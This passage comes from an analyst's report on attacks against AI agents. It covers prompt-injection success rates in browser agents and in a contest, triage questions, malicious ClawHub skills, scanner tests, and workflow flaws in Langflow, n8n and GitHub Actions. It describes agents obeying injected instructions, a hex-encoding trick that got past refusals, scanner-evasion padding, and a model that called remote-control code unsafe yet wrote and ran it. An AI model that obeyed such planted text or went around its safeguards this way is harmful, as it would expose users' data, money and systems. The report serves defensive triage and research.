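| NanoBrowser with GPT-5 | 41.7% | 22.9% | 79.0% |
| NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 37.0% | 85.8% |
| BrowserUse with GPT-5 | 53.0% | 19.2% | 92.3% |
| BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 45.3% | 76.9% |

This table uses "direct" in an unusual sense, for attacks that alter the user's instruction to the agent. Few real attackers have that access, and the researchers included these attacks for comparison.

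Changing the model from GPT-5 to Gemini raised the success rate of indirect attacks by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser and by less than one point on BrowserUse. An analyst trying to reproduce an attack therefore needs to know the agent platform as well as the model.

Attacks meant to harm the user succeeded in about half of the runs but disrupted the user's task in fewer than one in five. A victim may well receive a normal-looking result, so a completed task does not show that the run was safe. Attacks succeeded more often when they resembled the task. When the attacker promoted a product from the category the user was shopping in, 71% of attacks succeeded on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser, compared with 31% and 28% for a product from a different category.

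The study covers one shop and two models from 2025 and tests no defences. A model judged the outcomes, and human reviewers agreed with it on attack success in about 91% of the runs they checked.

A public contest produced much lower rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes how 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant.

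Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. The contest included every participant's failed attempts, and a successful attack also had to meet rules on concealment. The StakeBench researchers started with a larger pool of templates and discarded many before measuring anything. The two studies also used different models and tasks. The probability that a given company will suffer an attack also depends on how often somebody tries, so neither figure measures it.

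A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 0.5% success rate, this chance is more than 50% after 139 attempts. manveerc, in *The Prompt Injection Problem*, cites a similar effect from Anthropic's own tests of Sonnet 4.6. With all safeguards on, attacks on an agent that operated a computer succeeded 8% of the time on the first try and 50% of the time with unlimited tries. Attacks on the same model in coding tasks succeeded 0% of the time, so a rate from one setting shouldn't be applied to another.

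### Questions for triage

#### Is the harm bad text or an unauthorised action?

A prompt attack can make an agent produce bad text, such as an insult to a customer, or take an action, such as forwarding the customer's invoices. A report of an action should include the name of the tool, the credentials it used and the data that moved. Text can also cause an action after the model has finished. In EchoLeak, Copilot only wrote an answer, but the browser sent data to the attacker when it loaded an image in that answer. Before filing a report as bad text, an analyst should check what the platform does with the output, in particular whether it loads images, previews links or passes the text to another program.

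#### Does the attack depend on one wording or on a missing permission check?

The analyst can rephrase the hostile text and run the attack again. If only the original wording works, the reporter has found a gap in a filter or in the model's training. Each such gap is easy to close, but attackers find others. Wu and colleagues tested custom GPTs that had refused the basic request to misuse a tool. "DAN", a well-known role-playing trick, failed on them, but requests written in hexadecimal code succeeded 75.8% of the time.

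The analyst should also make the same tool call by hand, without the model, using the agent's credentials. If the platform allows a call that its policy forbids, it is missing a permission check, which is a conventional vulnerability regardless of what the model does. If the policy allows the call, the analyst should then ask whether the agent needed that permission.

Some apparent protections work only if the attacker is careless. One StakeBench test used a hostile review to try to make the agent cancel an order. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 56% of runs when the star rating matched the review's negative tone and in 19% when the rating contradicted it. Because the attacker chooses both the rating and the text, they can make the two match.

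#### Can anyone reproduce it, and over how many runs?

A model can respond differently to the same input, so one failed attempt to reproduce an attack is weak evidence that the attack doesn't work. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time will fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. The formula above also gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once.

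| True success rate per run | Runs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 8.5% | 34 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The runs must be independent, so the tester must clear the agent's memory and restore its files before each one. The report should give the number of successes and the number of runs. Otherwise a result from "three tries" is ambiguous, because an attack that works in 30% of single runs works at least once in three tries about 66% of the time. StakeBench counts single runs, while the study of custom GPTs counts at least one success in three.

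Where the agent starts also affects how often an attack succeeds. On BrowserUse, one group of attacks succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent began at the shop's homepage and in 97.2% when it began at the hostile text. The researchers attribute most of the difference to agents that got lost before they reached the text. To test whether an agent resists an attack, an analyst should therefore start the agent at the hostile text, and should also record the model version and the platform's settings.

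### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection

Many engineers believe that nobody can patch prompt injection, because a model receives instructions and data as a single stream. manveerc concludes that the fix must come from the system's architecture, not from training.

The contest supports this view insofar as no model withstood every attack. But the least resistant model failed 17 times as often as the most resistant one, and the organisers found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general capability.

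Claims that a new filter or instruction has solved the problem need more caution. Wu and colleagues found that adding protective wording to reconstructed GPTs was effective, but they tested it with the same attacks as before, and a real attacker would change the attack. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* finds the same weakness across the field: researchers test defences mainly against handwritten templates, although 14 of the 37 attack papers use software to search for wording that works.

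The other view is that limits on the system can prevent harm even if the model obeys an attacker. OpenClaw's advice to operators reflects this view. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains EchoLeak as a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". A platform that removes any one of these prevents the data theft, even when the model follows all the attacker's instructions.

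Designers can impose such limits in several ways. One is to have the model plan its tool calls from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside content. Another is to track where each piece of data came from and stop untrusted data from triggering sensitive actions. The main drawback is reduced flexibility. According to Wang and colleagues' review, 34 of the 41 defences cannot handle tasks in which the agent must decide what to do from what it reads, such as following the setup instructions in a project's files.

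The same researchers built a benchmark of such tasks, AgentPI, and tested eight defences on it with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model. Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy, and another defence, Melon, stopped nearly all attacks that tried to switch the agent to a different tool. They did little against attacks that kept the right tool but changed a parameter, such as the account number for a payment, or that falsified a fact the agent's decision depended on. Progent also cut the agent's score on legitimate tasks to below 0.3 out of 1. *ARGUS* (2026) has since introduced a larger benchmark, with 40 tasks of this kind in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack.

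"Harmless" is therefore too strong as a general claim. A platform can prevent a particular harm, such as sending private data to an unknown site, but it has much more trouble when the agent must act on a value that legitimately comes from an outside document. An agent that pays invoices has to get the account number from somewhere, and a policy that permits payments will permit a payment to the attacker unless it also restricts who can be paid.

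The two views lead to different standards for calling a reported attack fixed. If the only change was a filter, further training or new wording in the system prompt, the analyst should record the attack as mitigated rather than fixed. The entry should give the model version and the attack's success rate before and after the change, and someone should repeat the test when the model changes.

Calling an attack "fixed" for a named sink is justified when the action fails even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. An engineer can test this without a model by submitting the attacker's tool call directly and confirming that the platform blocks it. For EchoLeak, the equivalent test would be to put the attacker's image into a Copilot answer by hand and check that no data leaves through the browser or the Teams service. The result doesn't depend on chance, so it is better evidence than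 a hundred refusals by the model. However, it covers only that sink, and an attack that uses another needs a new report.

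## Attacks through third-party modules

A module attack starts before the agent has a task, when someone installs an add-on that the attacker has published.

Most of the recent research on these attacks concerns skills. A skill is a package that contains a file of plain-language instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. Claude Code introduced skills in October 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's command-line agents also support them. OpenClaw has a marketplace for skills called ClawHub.

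Before skills existed, Umar Iqbal, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner (2023) studied ChatGPT plugins and classified possible attacks by the parties involved, such as a plugin against a user or one plugin against another. Those plugins ran on their developers' servers. As Liu, Chen and colleagues explain in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a skill runs on the user's own machine with all of that user's privileges, so a malicious one can reach files that a ChatGPT plugin could not.

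### From publication to execution

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for a successful attack: a user installs the module, the model selects it for a task, and its code does something harmful. The attacker can prepare for these conditions at each stage of the module's lifecycle.

Third-party modules are easy to publish. According to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, at first anyone whose GitHub account was more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. Two other large registries, Skills.rest and SkillsMP, build their lists mainly by crawling public GitHub repositories, and neither vets what it lists.

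The attacker needs a convincing name and description for the listing. Liu, Chen and colleagues traced 54.1% of the malicious skills they confirmed to a single actor, who used a template to imitate known brands. The attacker may also have to get past a scanner. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ClawHub skill with a harmful command at the top of its README file, followed by 22 MB of padding. Many scanners skip files above a certain size, and Unit 42 found the skill still available for download.

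Users accept a package as a whole when they install it. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the danger of this with a skill advertised as a GIF maker. Once approved, it could download and run ransomware without asking the user again. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between what users approve and what skills do the "consent gap".

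An agent normally loads only an installed skill's metadata at first, such as its description, tags and trigger conditions. If these match the user's request, the agent reads the full instructions and may then run the skill's scripts. An attacker can therefore write metadata that matches common requests, or add a prompt that tells the model to prefer this skill over others. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a poisoned skill that silently replaced a legitimate function, so a user who made an ordinary request received the attacker's output.

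The module runs with the agent's privileges. The agent passes it only certain values, so it does not automatically see the user's request or the agent's earlier actions, but it can read files on the machine, including the agent's memory and stored credentials. The harmful part may be code or text. One calculator skill had a script that gave an outsider remote control of the computer. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a code-review skill whose comments contained hidden instructions for the agent to approve any code marked "security-exempt" and to send conversations to an outside address.

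A module can also become hostile after someone has checked it. An attacker may take over the author's account, the repository or another package that the module depends on. Sometimes a module can become hostile without an update. A ClawHub skill called money-radar, which posed as an adviser on financial products, fetched its list of recommendations from an outside site every time it ran. The publisher could change the agent's advice by changing that list, without touching the installed files. Inspecting only those files therefore does not show what the agent recommended in the past.

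### Three findings with three owners

Besides the malicious artefacts and vulnerabilities distinguished earlier, modules can cause a third problem when the loader gives every module too much authority. The ticket connector from the first section could be involved in any of the three.

| Finding | Example in the ticket connector | Who removes the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious module | It sends the company's login token to its author | The registry withdraws it, and the deployer deletes the installed copy |
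| Vulnerable but honest module | It writes the token to a log that other users can read | The module author publishes a corrected version |
| Loader that grants too much authority | Any connector can read every credential on the platform, although this one needs only one | The platform vendor limits what modules can reach |

*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) similarly separates a skill's intent from its authority. A skill with harmless content can be risky because it has too much authority, and one that a scanner rates as high-risk may be legitimate, such as a penetration-testing skill that has to look for credentials.

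Concealment and several suspicious actions that serve one purpose suggest that a module is malicious rather than carelessly written. A programmer might log a token by mistake, but is much less likely to accidentally search a disk for keys, encode them and send them to an undocumented address. The malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed had an average of 4.03 such weaknesses each, typically spread over three phases of an attack. All of the most advanced ones had functions missing from their descriptions.

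The analyst should test the loader separately by asking what a harmless module could have read if it had been loaded in place of the reported one. If it could have read the user's whole home folder, deleting the reported module won't fix that problem. Deng and colleagues criticise OpenClaw for loading plugins without strict integrity checks and for giving privileged access to the host machine. They also note that legitimate skills often expose keys and tokens while they run, so one incident can involve both an honest author's mistake and a loader that increased the damage.

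Vendors may not accept excessive authority as a defect, especially if they already warn users about it, as n8n does. The analyst should still record it separately, because otherwise the next hostile module will look like an unrelated incident.

### Does "26.1% vulnerable" mean exploitable?

In December 2025 Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from Skills.rest and SkillsMP. They removed duplicates, very short files, skills in languages other than English and skills whose repositories had disappeared. They reported at least one vulnerability in 8,126 (26.1%) of the 31,132 skills that remained. Other researchers now cite the figure without its qualifications. Deng and colleagues, for example, write that about 26% of community tools contain security vulnerabilities.

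The figure comes from a scanner that searches for 14 patterns and uses a language model to judge the skills it flags. Its definition of "vulnerability" covers deliberate malware, careless code and patterns that might enable harm. Nearly half of the flagged skills (12.8% of all skills) had only low-severity patterns, such as excessive permissions or a dependency without a fixed version number. A missing version number causes harm only if someone publishes a malicious version of the dependency. Another 8.1% of skills had patterns of ambiguous intent, and 5.2% had high-severity ones, such as deliberately obscured code or hidden instructions.

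Two researchers checked the scanner against 200 skills that they labelled by hand. They agreed with 86.7% of its flags, and it flagged 82.5% of the skills they labelled vulnerable. But they used the same 14 patterns as the scanner, so the results show that it can find those patterns, not whether an attacker could exploit them.

The paper is inconsistent about whether anyone ran the skills. Its ethics statement says the team did not run any potentially malicious skills or test whether the flaws were exploitable. One appendix leaves such tests to future work, but the next reports a test of 25 skills in isolated containers, in which 18 behaved maliciously, four gave unclear results and three were false alarms. Even if this test took place, the team picked the 25 from the most suspicious cases, so the 72% rate of malicious behavior cannot be applied to all 8,126.

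A month later, an overlapping team did a larger study that included running skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries and used pattern matching to select 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each in a container containing fake credentials and monitored its files and network traffic. They found suspicious behavior in 762 cases, and manual review confirmed that 157 skills, or 0.16% of the 98,380, were malicious. The registries removed all 157.

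This is a count of malicious skills, so the share of skills with a flaw that an attacker could exploit is still unknown. The team excluded honest mistakes, stopped each run after 60 seconds and never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. The "26.1% vulnerable" figure is best read as the share of skills that deserve a closer look.

The scanner flagged 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of those with instructions alone. The paper calls this "2.12× more likely", but 2.12 is the ratio of the odds (flagged skills divided by unflagged ones). The probability of a flag was only about 1.7 times as high with scripts. Part of the difference may arise because scripts give the scanner more code to match. Recent maintenance made no significant difference to whether a skill was flagged, so a recent update is poor evidence that a skill is safe.

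### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Neither study covers ClawHub, which became the best-documented case of malicious modules in a working marketplace. An early report, Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*, said that attackers uploaded at least 14 malicious skills posing as cryptocurrency tools between 27 and 29 January 2026. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a notice dated 4 February, reported that more than 230 had been found on ClawHub and GitHub by 1 February.

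Koi Security then audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12% (The Hacker News, 2026). VPN Central reported 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February, from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. These counts cover different dates and collections and probably overlap, so adding them would probably count some packages twice. VPN Central is also the weakest source, but *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, likewise describes attackers who registered as developers and uploaded disguised skills in bulk.

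Most of the malicious skills used the same trick. Of the 341 that Koi found, 335 had instructions to install a "prerequisite" that was really Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake prerequisite in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub repositories (86.3%) and attributes this narrow range of methods to a few large campaigns.

If the user manually runs the command that a skill lists as a prerequisite, the attack meets only the first of the three conditions in *MalTool*. The model never has to select the skill, and the skill's own code can be clean because the malware comes from another server. This is still a module attack, with the command as a further step. The analyst should note whether the user or the agent ran the command.

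Unit 42 describes what the registry did next. ClawHub removed the early skills or marked them as malicious. It also started to screen skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, and with a tool called ClawScan, and it blocked downloads of those flagged as malicious. Between February and May 2026 Unit 42 still found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked:

- Two posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the fake prerequisite again, with a different data-stealing program. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of them.
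- One was the skill with the 22 MB of padding. Another company, JFrog, had disclosed it publicly in March, and it was still available in mid-May.
- money-radar sent every financial recommendation through links that earned its publisher a commission.
- letssendit instructed agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any.

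After Unit 42 reported all five, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. On 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help with the screening. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, so Unit 42 has a commercial interest in the subject. Five examples also do not show how many others got through. The last two made money through instructions to the agent, so a scanner that looks for known malware would have found little in them.

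### How well scanners find malicious code

Hu and colleagues listed 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, grouped by the security property each one violates. They then tested six scanners, including VirusTotal, on malicious tools they had generated.

| Property | Harmful behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Confidentiality | Sending out the data the agent passes to the tool; saving that data to a file for later theft; sending out stored files; searching for credentials; using stolen credentials |
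| Integrity | Adding false records to the agent's memory or knowledge base; deleting files; deleting database records; downloading an attacker's program |
| Availability | Occupying the processor; occupying the graphics processor; stalling the agent with slow responses; encrypting files |

The list leaves out harm done purely through instructions, such as the letssendit scheme.

For each behaviour, a language model wrote candidate tools and an automatic checker ran them. The checker accepted a tool only if the harmful behaviour occurred and the code differed enough from earlier examples. This produced 1,300 purely malicious tools. The researchers then hid such code inside 5,727 real tools, where it would run whenever an agent called the tool. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all 130 still did their advertised job. Commercial models' safety training did not prevent any of this.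 A working malicious tool cost one to four cents on average.

For comparison, the scanners also checked 1,147 repositories of real tools presumed harmless. The table averages the published results over all behaviours and repositories.

| Scanner | Purely malicious tools missed | Real tools with hidden code missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal | 100% | nearly 100% | 0% |
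| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| A flag from any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Combining all six gave the highest overall accuracy, 81.4%, but flagging every item would have scored about 86%, because that share of the test items was malicious. In a real registry, nearly all modules are harmless. If 16 skills in 10,000 were malicious, as in the survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues, a scanner that flagged 66% of harmless ones would raise about 6,500 false alarms.

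The combined scanner also appears to do better when malicious code is hidden inside a real tool, but this is probably largely because it flags most real tools, even when they contain no malicious code.

Detection depended heavily on what the malicious tool did. Cisco's scanner missed only 5% of the purely malicious tools that sent the agent's data to a remote server, but it missed every one that added false records to a database. A clean scan is therefore evidence only about the behaviours that the scanner can detect.

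VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware, but these tools were new. It may do better against a campaign that distributes a familiar program such as Atomic Stealer. Still, a pass from VirusTotal is weak evidence that a new module is safe.

### Questions to ask about a reported module

To investigate a module's publisher, the analyst should first check the account's other modules, since a few accounts can be responsible for hundreds of malicious uploads. Having few followers is not suspicious in itself, as the median author in *Agent Skills in the Wild* had eight. An old account isn't proof of honesty, because 89% of authors had accounts more than a year old and an attacker can take one over. If the module used to be harmless, the analyst should find out who published the installed version.

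The report should include the module's description and the wording of any permission request, as they appeared on the day of installation, to show whether the user agreed to the harmful action or only to installing the package. If the module was described as an "image converter" but read login keys, concealment is likely. If its description openly listed access to every file, the problem may be a careless author or a platform that allows such requests.

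The analyst should account for everything the module could have read, even if the logs show only one stolen file. On a personal agent, this usually includes saved passwords and keys, the agent's memory and the user's documents. If the module runs on its author's server, the analyst should start with the data the agent sent there. The author can change such a module at any time, and outsiders cannot inspect its code.

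Removing a skill from the registry may not remove installed copies. Unit 42 describes the deletion of the five skills from the marketplace but does not mention copies on users' machines. Deployers should assume that those copies still work unless the platform's documentation shows otherwise. If a registry only indexes GitHub, the repository may also stay online after the listing is removed.

Deleting the local copy of a malicious skill may not end the attack. Some early ClawHub skills set up a scheduled job that kept contacting the attacker's server after the skill was gone. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes others that planted more hidden skills. The deployer should therefore check scheduled jobs, the remaining skills and the agent's memory before replacing any credentials, because a leftover program could steal the new ones too.

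## Attacks through workflows

An attacker can submit their own workflow for the platform to execute, tamper with a shared workflow that other people reuse, or send malicious data to a legitimate workflow that passes it to a model. These three attacks differ in what the attacker wrote and in what has to change afterwards, although an incident report may describe any of them as a "workflow attack".

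| Attack | What the attacker writes | What makes it possible | Input class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplied workflow | The definition that the engine runs | A platform that accepts definitions from this person | Workflow |
| Tampered shared workflow | Changes to a definition that others trust | People or agents who reuse it without checking | Workflow if an engine runs it, prompt if a model reads it as guidance |
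| Hostile data in an honest workflow | An issue, a chat message or a form entry | A workflow that gives this text to a model | Prompt |

### Workflows that the attacker supplies

Two Langflow flaws show how this attack works and how a fix can be incomplete. Both are in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, where CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists flaws that attackers have used.

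GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) describes the earlier flaw. Langflow has an endpoint (an address at which a server accepts one kind of request) that checks Python code. Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could send code to this endpoint without logging in, and the server would run it. The fix was to require a login. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 5 May 2025, four weeks after the flaw was published. More than a year later, attackers were still looking for servers without the fix. On 22 July 2026, decoy servers run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors attacks, recorded 32 connections aimed at this flaw. Two entries on GCVE's page conflict on whether ransomware groups have used it, but analysts can check CISA's catalogue directly.

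The later flaw, CVE-2026-33017, described in the first section, let a visitor replace a public flow with their own. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the visitor supplied the replacement through an optional parameter in the request. Langflow then ran, without a sandbox, any Python code in that flow using Python's `exec` function.

The 2025 fix left this flaw in place because it restricted one route to code execution without changing the execution itself. Both endpoints ran Python supplied by unauthenticated users. The developers required a login for the code checker, but they could not do the same for public flows, which exist for people who have no login. The public endpoint should not have let visitors supply their own flow definition, and the direct remedy is to build only the stored flow.

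The weakness labels on the two records could mislead someone looking for the right fix. VulnCheck, which assigned the 2025 identifier, labelled that flaw only as missing authentication, which suggests adding a login. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) later added code injection, which describes the deeper problem. The 2026 record has both kinds of label, but an engineer who read only "missing authentication" would propose a login, which would disable the public feature. When a fix only adds a login, an analyst should ask the vendor which other endpoints lead to the same sink.

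The login check added in 2025 may not stop anyone on a Langflow server with automatic login switched on. CVE-2025-34291, a chained attack covered in a later section, is another reason not to rely on a login alone.

GCVE published the record on 20 March 2026. CISA confirmed exploitation on 25 March and set 8 April as the deadline for action, so a monthly update schedule would have been too slow. The record also links to an article by the security company Sysdig on how attackers compromised Langflow pipelines "in 20 hours", but it is not clear from the record when those 20 hours began.

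The sources also differ on which version is safe. The project's entry gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version, while the NVD lists only versions before 1.8.2 as affected. A scanner that relies on the NVD could therefore pass a server running 1.8.2, which the project considers vulnerable. Deployers should treat 1.9.0 as the earliest safe version.

CVE-2025-3248 fits the workflow class less well than CVE-2026-33017 because the attacker supplies only code, which a checking function runs before any flow exists. Under a strict reading of the tie-breaking rule, the label would be "none". "Workflow" is still more useful, since Langflow components consist of such code and the two flaws have the same sink. The analyst should note that the attacker did not need a complete flow.

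### When the attacker may already edit workflows

The outsiders who attacked Langflow had no permission to supply workflows, but reports about n8n can involve people who do. For example, GitLab's advisory database lists the n8n node that runs commands on the host machine as a risk. An attacker needs an account with permission to edit workflows to use that node.

Whether this is a vulnerability depends on what the account was supposed to allow. On a server with one user, the person who edits workflows also administers the machine, so the node gives them no new access. On a shared server, the node could cross a trust boundary by letting an employee who should only be connecting a mailbox to a spreadsheet read files that belong to colleagues or to n8n itself.

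Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research had to make this distinction before they attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025, as described in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). One product was a platform where customers could design chatbot agents, give them tools and publish them at a public address. Customers could also write their own tools in Python, which the platform would run.

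The testers looked for ways an agent's author could escape the sandbox, gain extra privileges or reach resources the platform was not supposed to share. They treated a malicious agent as out of scope because any customer could build one, and doing so would not reveal a flaw in the platform.

A workflow author could run system commands inside the container (an isolated environment for running software) that hosted the agents. Outgoing connections from the container were unrestricted, and it still had access to sensitive resources on the host. It also held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Its storage persisted between sessions, so one customer could come across files from another's work.

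The model provided little protection. When the testers asked an agent to write code that would give them remote control of the container, the model flagged the code as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it. The tool builder also had a debugging page that ran an author's code without involving the model.

The developers had imposed few restrictions because they saw the product as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before serious use. That is reasonable for a customer's own agent, but only the platform's operator can secure a container that customers share with strangers.

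An analyst can apply the same test to any report from a workflow author by asking whose resources the workflow reached.

- If it reached only the author's own data, by means the platform openly offers, there is no vulnerability.
- If it reached the host, the platform's credentials or another customer's data, there is one, even though the platform lets authors run code.
- If it stayed within its limits but deceived the people who used it, it is a malicious artefact, and the operator should take it down.

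Whether a report describes a vulnerability can change with the product. Langflow's developers would once have closed some reports about custom components as expected behaviour, but now that Langflow restricts those components, the same reports could describe a way around the restriction.

Eykholt and colleagues tested only two products and do not name them, so their findings are weak evidence of how common such flaws are. The findings do undermine the assumption that a company's internal reviews would have caught these flaws.

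### Shared workflows that someone has altered

People who reuse a workflow trust whoever wrote it and whoever stores it. n8n users exchange workflows as files, and the engine runs an imported file just as it would run one the user wrote. Researchers have also proposed a more automatic system in which agents upload records of how they completed tasks, a central service turns the records into general workflows, and other agents retrieve those workflows for similar tasks.

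In *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories*, Li, Chen and Li (2026) measured what happens if an attacker takes over such a service. They assumed the attacker could read and change everything in the repository. The attacker altered workflows by deleting an important step, inserting a misleading one, replacing a step or changing the order. Agents built on three small open models then followed the altered workflows on tests of mathematics, programming and fact-checking.

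The largest drop in accuracy was 73.16 percentage points, for LongChat-13B on the MathQA mathematics problems. The model solved 83.53% of them with correct workflows and 10.37% after the attacker reordered the steps. Across all models and the four separate test sets, average accuracy fell from about 62% to about 17%. The smallest drop was 17 points, for a model that had solved only 34% of the fact-checking tasks before the attack.

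In Li and colleagues' published results, deleting steps from a workflow did the most damage. It turned about 80% of previously correct answers into wrong ones on average, compared with 75% for inserting steps and 70% for replacing them. A reviewer who looks only for suspicious additions would therefore miss the most effective change in this experiment. Li and colleagues nevertheless call replacement and insertion the most damaging changes.

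The experiment shows how far these agents trusted a workflow once the repository was compromised, but not how easily an attacker could compromise it. Its models are small by current standards, and a stronger model might detect that the steps make no sense. The only harm tested was wrong answers. On a platform with real credentials, an altered workflow could also send data out or delete it.

These workflows also differ from an n8n file because the agent's model is the first component to interpret them, using the retrieved steps in its planning. The tie-breaking rule therefore puts the attack in the prompt class. Tampering with an n8n file belongs to the workflow class because the engine runs the altered steps whether or not a model would follow them.

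#### Checking a shared workflow

Li and colleagues also propose a defence in which each agent signs its task record with a private key before uploading it. An agent that retrieves a workflow also retrieves several of the signed records it is based on and verifies that nobody has changed them. A small model then checks whether each step of the workflow matches the records, and the agent rejects a step that too few records support. To save time, the agent fetches records only for the branch it is about to follow.

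This check caught 80% of altered workflows on average and wrongly rejected about 15% of correct ones. The signatures are reliable, but they cover the records and not the workflow, which the central service writes. The errors come from the model's comparison of the workflow with the records. An attacker could also try again with a subtler change after each rejection.

A workflow file with a single author is easier to protect. If the author signs the file, any later change invalidates the signature, so tampering can be detected without relying on a model's judgement. A signature doesn't protect against a dishonest author, so whoever imports the file should still read its code nodes and check which credentials it requests.

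Honest mistakes also spread through shared workflows. GitHub's official collection of starter workflows contained one that used a model to summarise new issues and had a flaw that let a stranger run commands. GitHub corrected it in late February 2026, but Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, found 93 projects whose workflows still used the old version. Correcting a template does not update existing copies, so each deployer has to find and update their own.

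### Hostile data in an honest workflow

The GitHub Actions service runs automated jobs like the one in the earlier issue-comment case. Each workflow consists of jobs, and each job consists of steps that run commands or call ready-made components called actions. Some actions now send a prompt to a model or start a complete coding agent.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two paths through which a stranger's text can do harm in such a workflow. A workflow for labeling new issues in the repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contained both. One job put the issue's title and text into a prompt and asked Codex to choose labels. A second job read the answer and applied the labels with a command.

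On the **prompt-to-agent** path, the stranger's text causes the agent to misuse its tools. In the labelling workflow, an issue could contain instructions that Codex followed when it was supposed to be choosing labels. What the attacker can achieve depends on the agent's tools and credentials.

On the **prompt-to-script** path, the attacker's text influences the model's answer and a later step acts on that answer, so the attack can work even if the model has no tools. In the labelling workflow, an attacker could at least determine which labels the second job applied.

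GitHub's starter workflow had a serious prompt-to-script flaw. It placed the model's summary between single quotation marks inside a shell command. If the summary contained a single quotation mark, the shell would treat the rest of the summary as part of the command. An attacker could write an issue that led the model to produce such a summary. An apostrophe in a harmless summary could also break the command, which suggests that nobody had tested the template with ordinary text. The corrected version passes the summary to the command as a value.

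An example workflow from Google had a milder flaw. It asked Gemini to return an issue number and a list of labels for each issue. The workflow checked the labels but not the number, so an attacker could write an issue that changed the labels on somebody else's issue. Google corrected the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw. Some form of the example had already been used in more than 100 other workflows.

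#### How common these flaws are

Wang and colleagues examined 13,392 GitHub workflows that use an AI action. Their program, TaintAWI, traces text from a stranger through the workflow to a prompt, and from the model's answer to later commands. It flagged 519 workflows, and after checking them by hand, the researchers judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows examined. Of these 496, 419 had a prompt-to-script path, 103 had a prompt-to-agent path and 26 had both.

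"Exploitable" here means that the researchers found an open attack path by reading the workflow. They acknowledge that such a path can be hard to use in practice, for example because a project has its own rules or its jobs no longer run.

*Comment and Control* used a program called JAW, which looks for a path to the agent, runs a copy of the workflow in a private test environment with fake credentials, and rewrites the attack until it works. The study covered 112,568 GitHub workflows and 9,154 public n8n templates, and found that attackers could hijack 4,174 of the workflows and eight of the templates.

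| | Wang and colleagues | *Comment and Control* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub workflows examined | 13,392, all using an AI action | 112,568, with or without AI |
| n8n templates examined | None | 9,154 |
| How the researchers confirmed a finding | Manual review | Attacks on test copies |
| Attacks that a maintainer must trigger | Not counted | Counted |
| Findings | 496 | 4,174 on GitHub, 8 on n8n |

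The GitHub rate in *Comment and Control* is coincidentally also 3.7%. Many of its 112,568 workflows presumably contain no model, so the rate among those with an agent must be higher. One reason for the higher rate is that the study includes attacks in which a maintainer starts the job, whereas Wang and colleagues treat a maintainer's approval as an effective guard.

The 4,174 workflows use 15 popular actions between them, so many share the same flaw. Changing one action can protect many workflows at once.

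The eight n8n templates are less than 0.1% of those examined, but this doesn't establish that n8n is much safer, because users add their own triggers, tools and credentials to templates. In one of the eight, a chat message could make the agent run an attacker's database commands. In another, a Telegram message could make the agent run shell commands on the host, so anyone who can message the bot could do something that otherwise requires permission to edit workflows.

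#### Which actions cause the trouble

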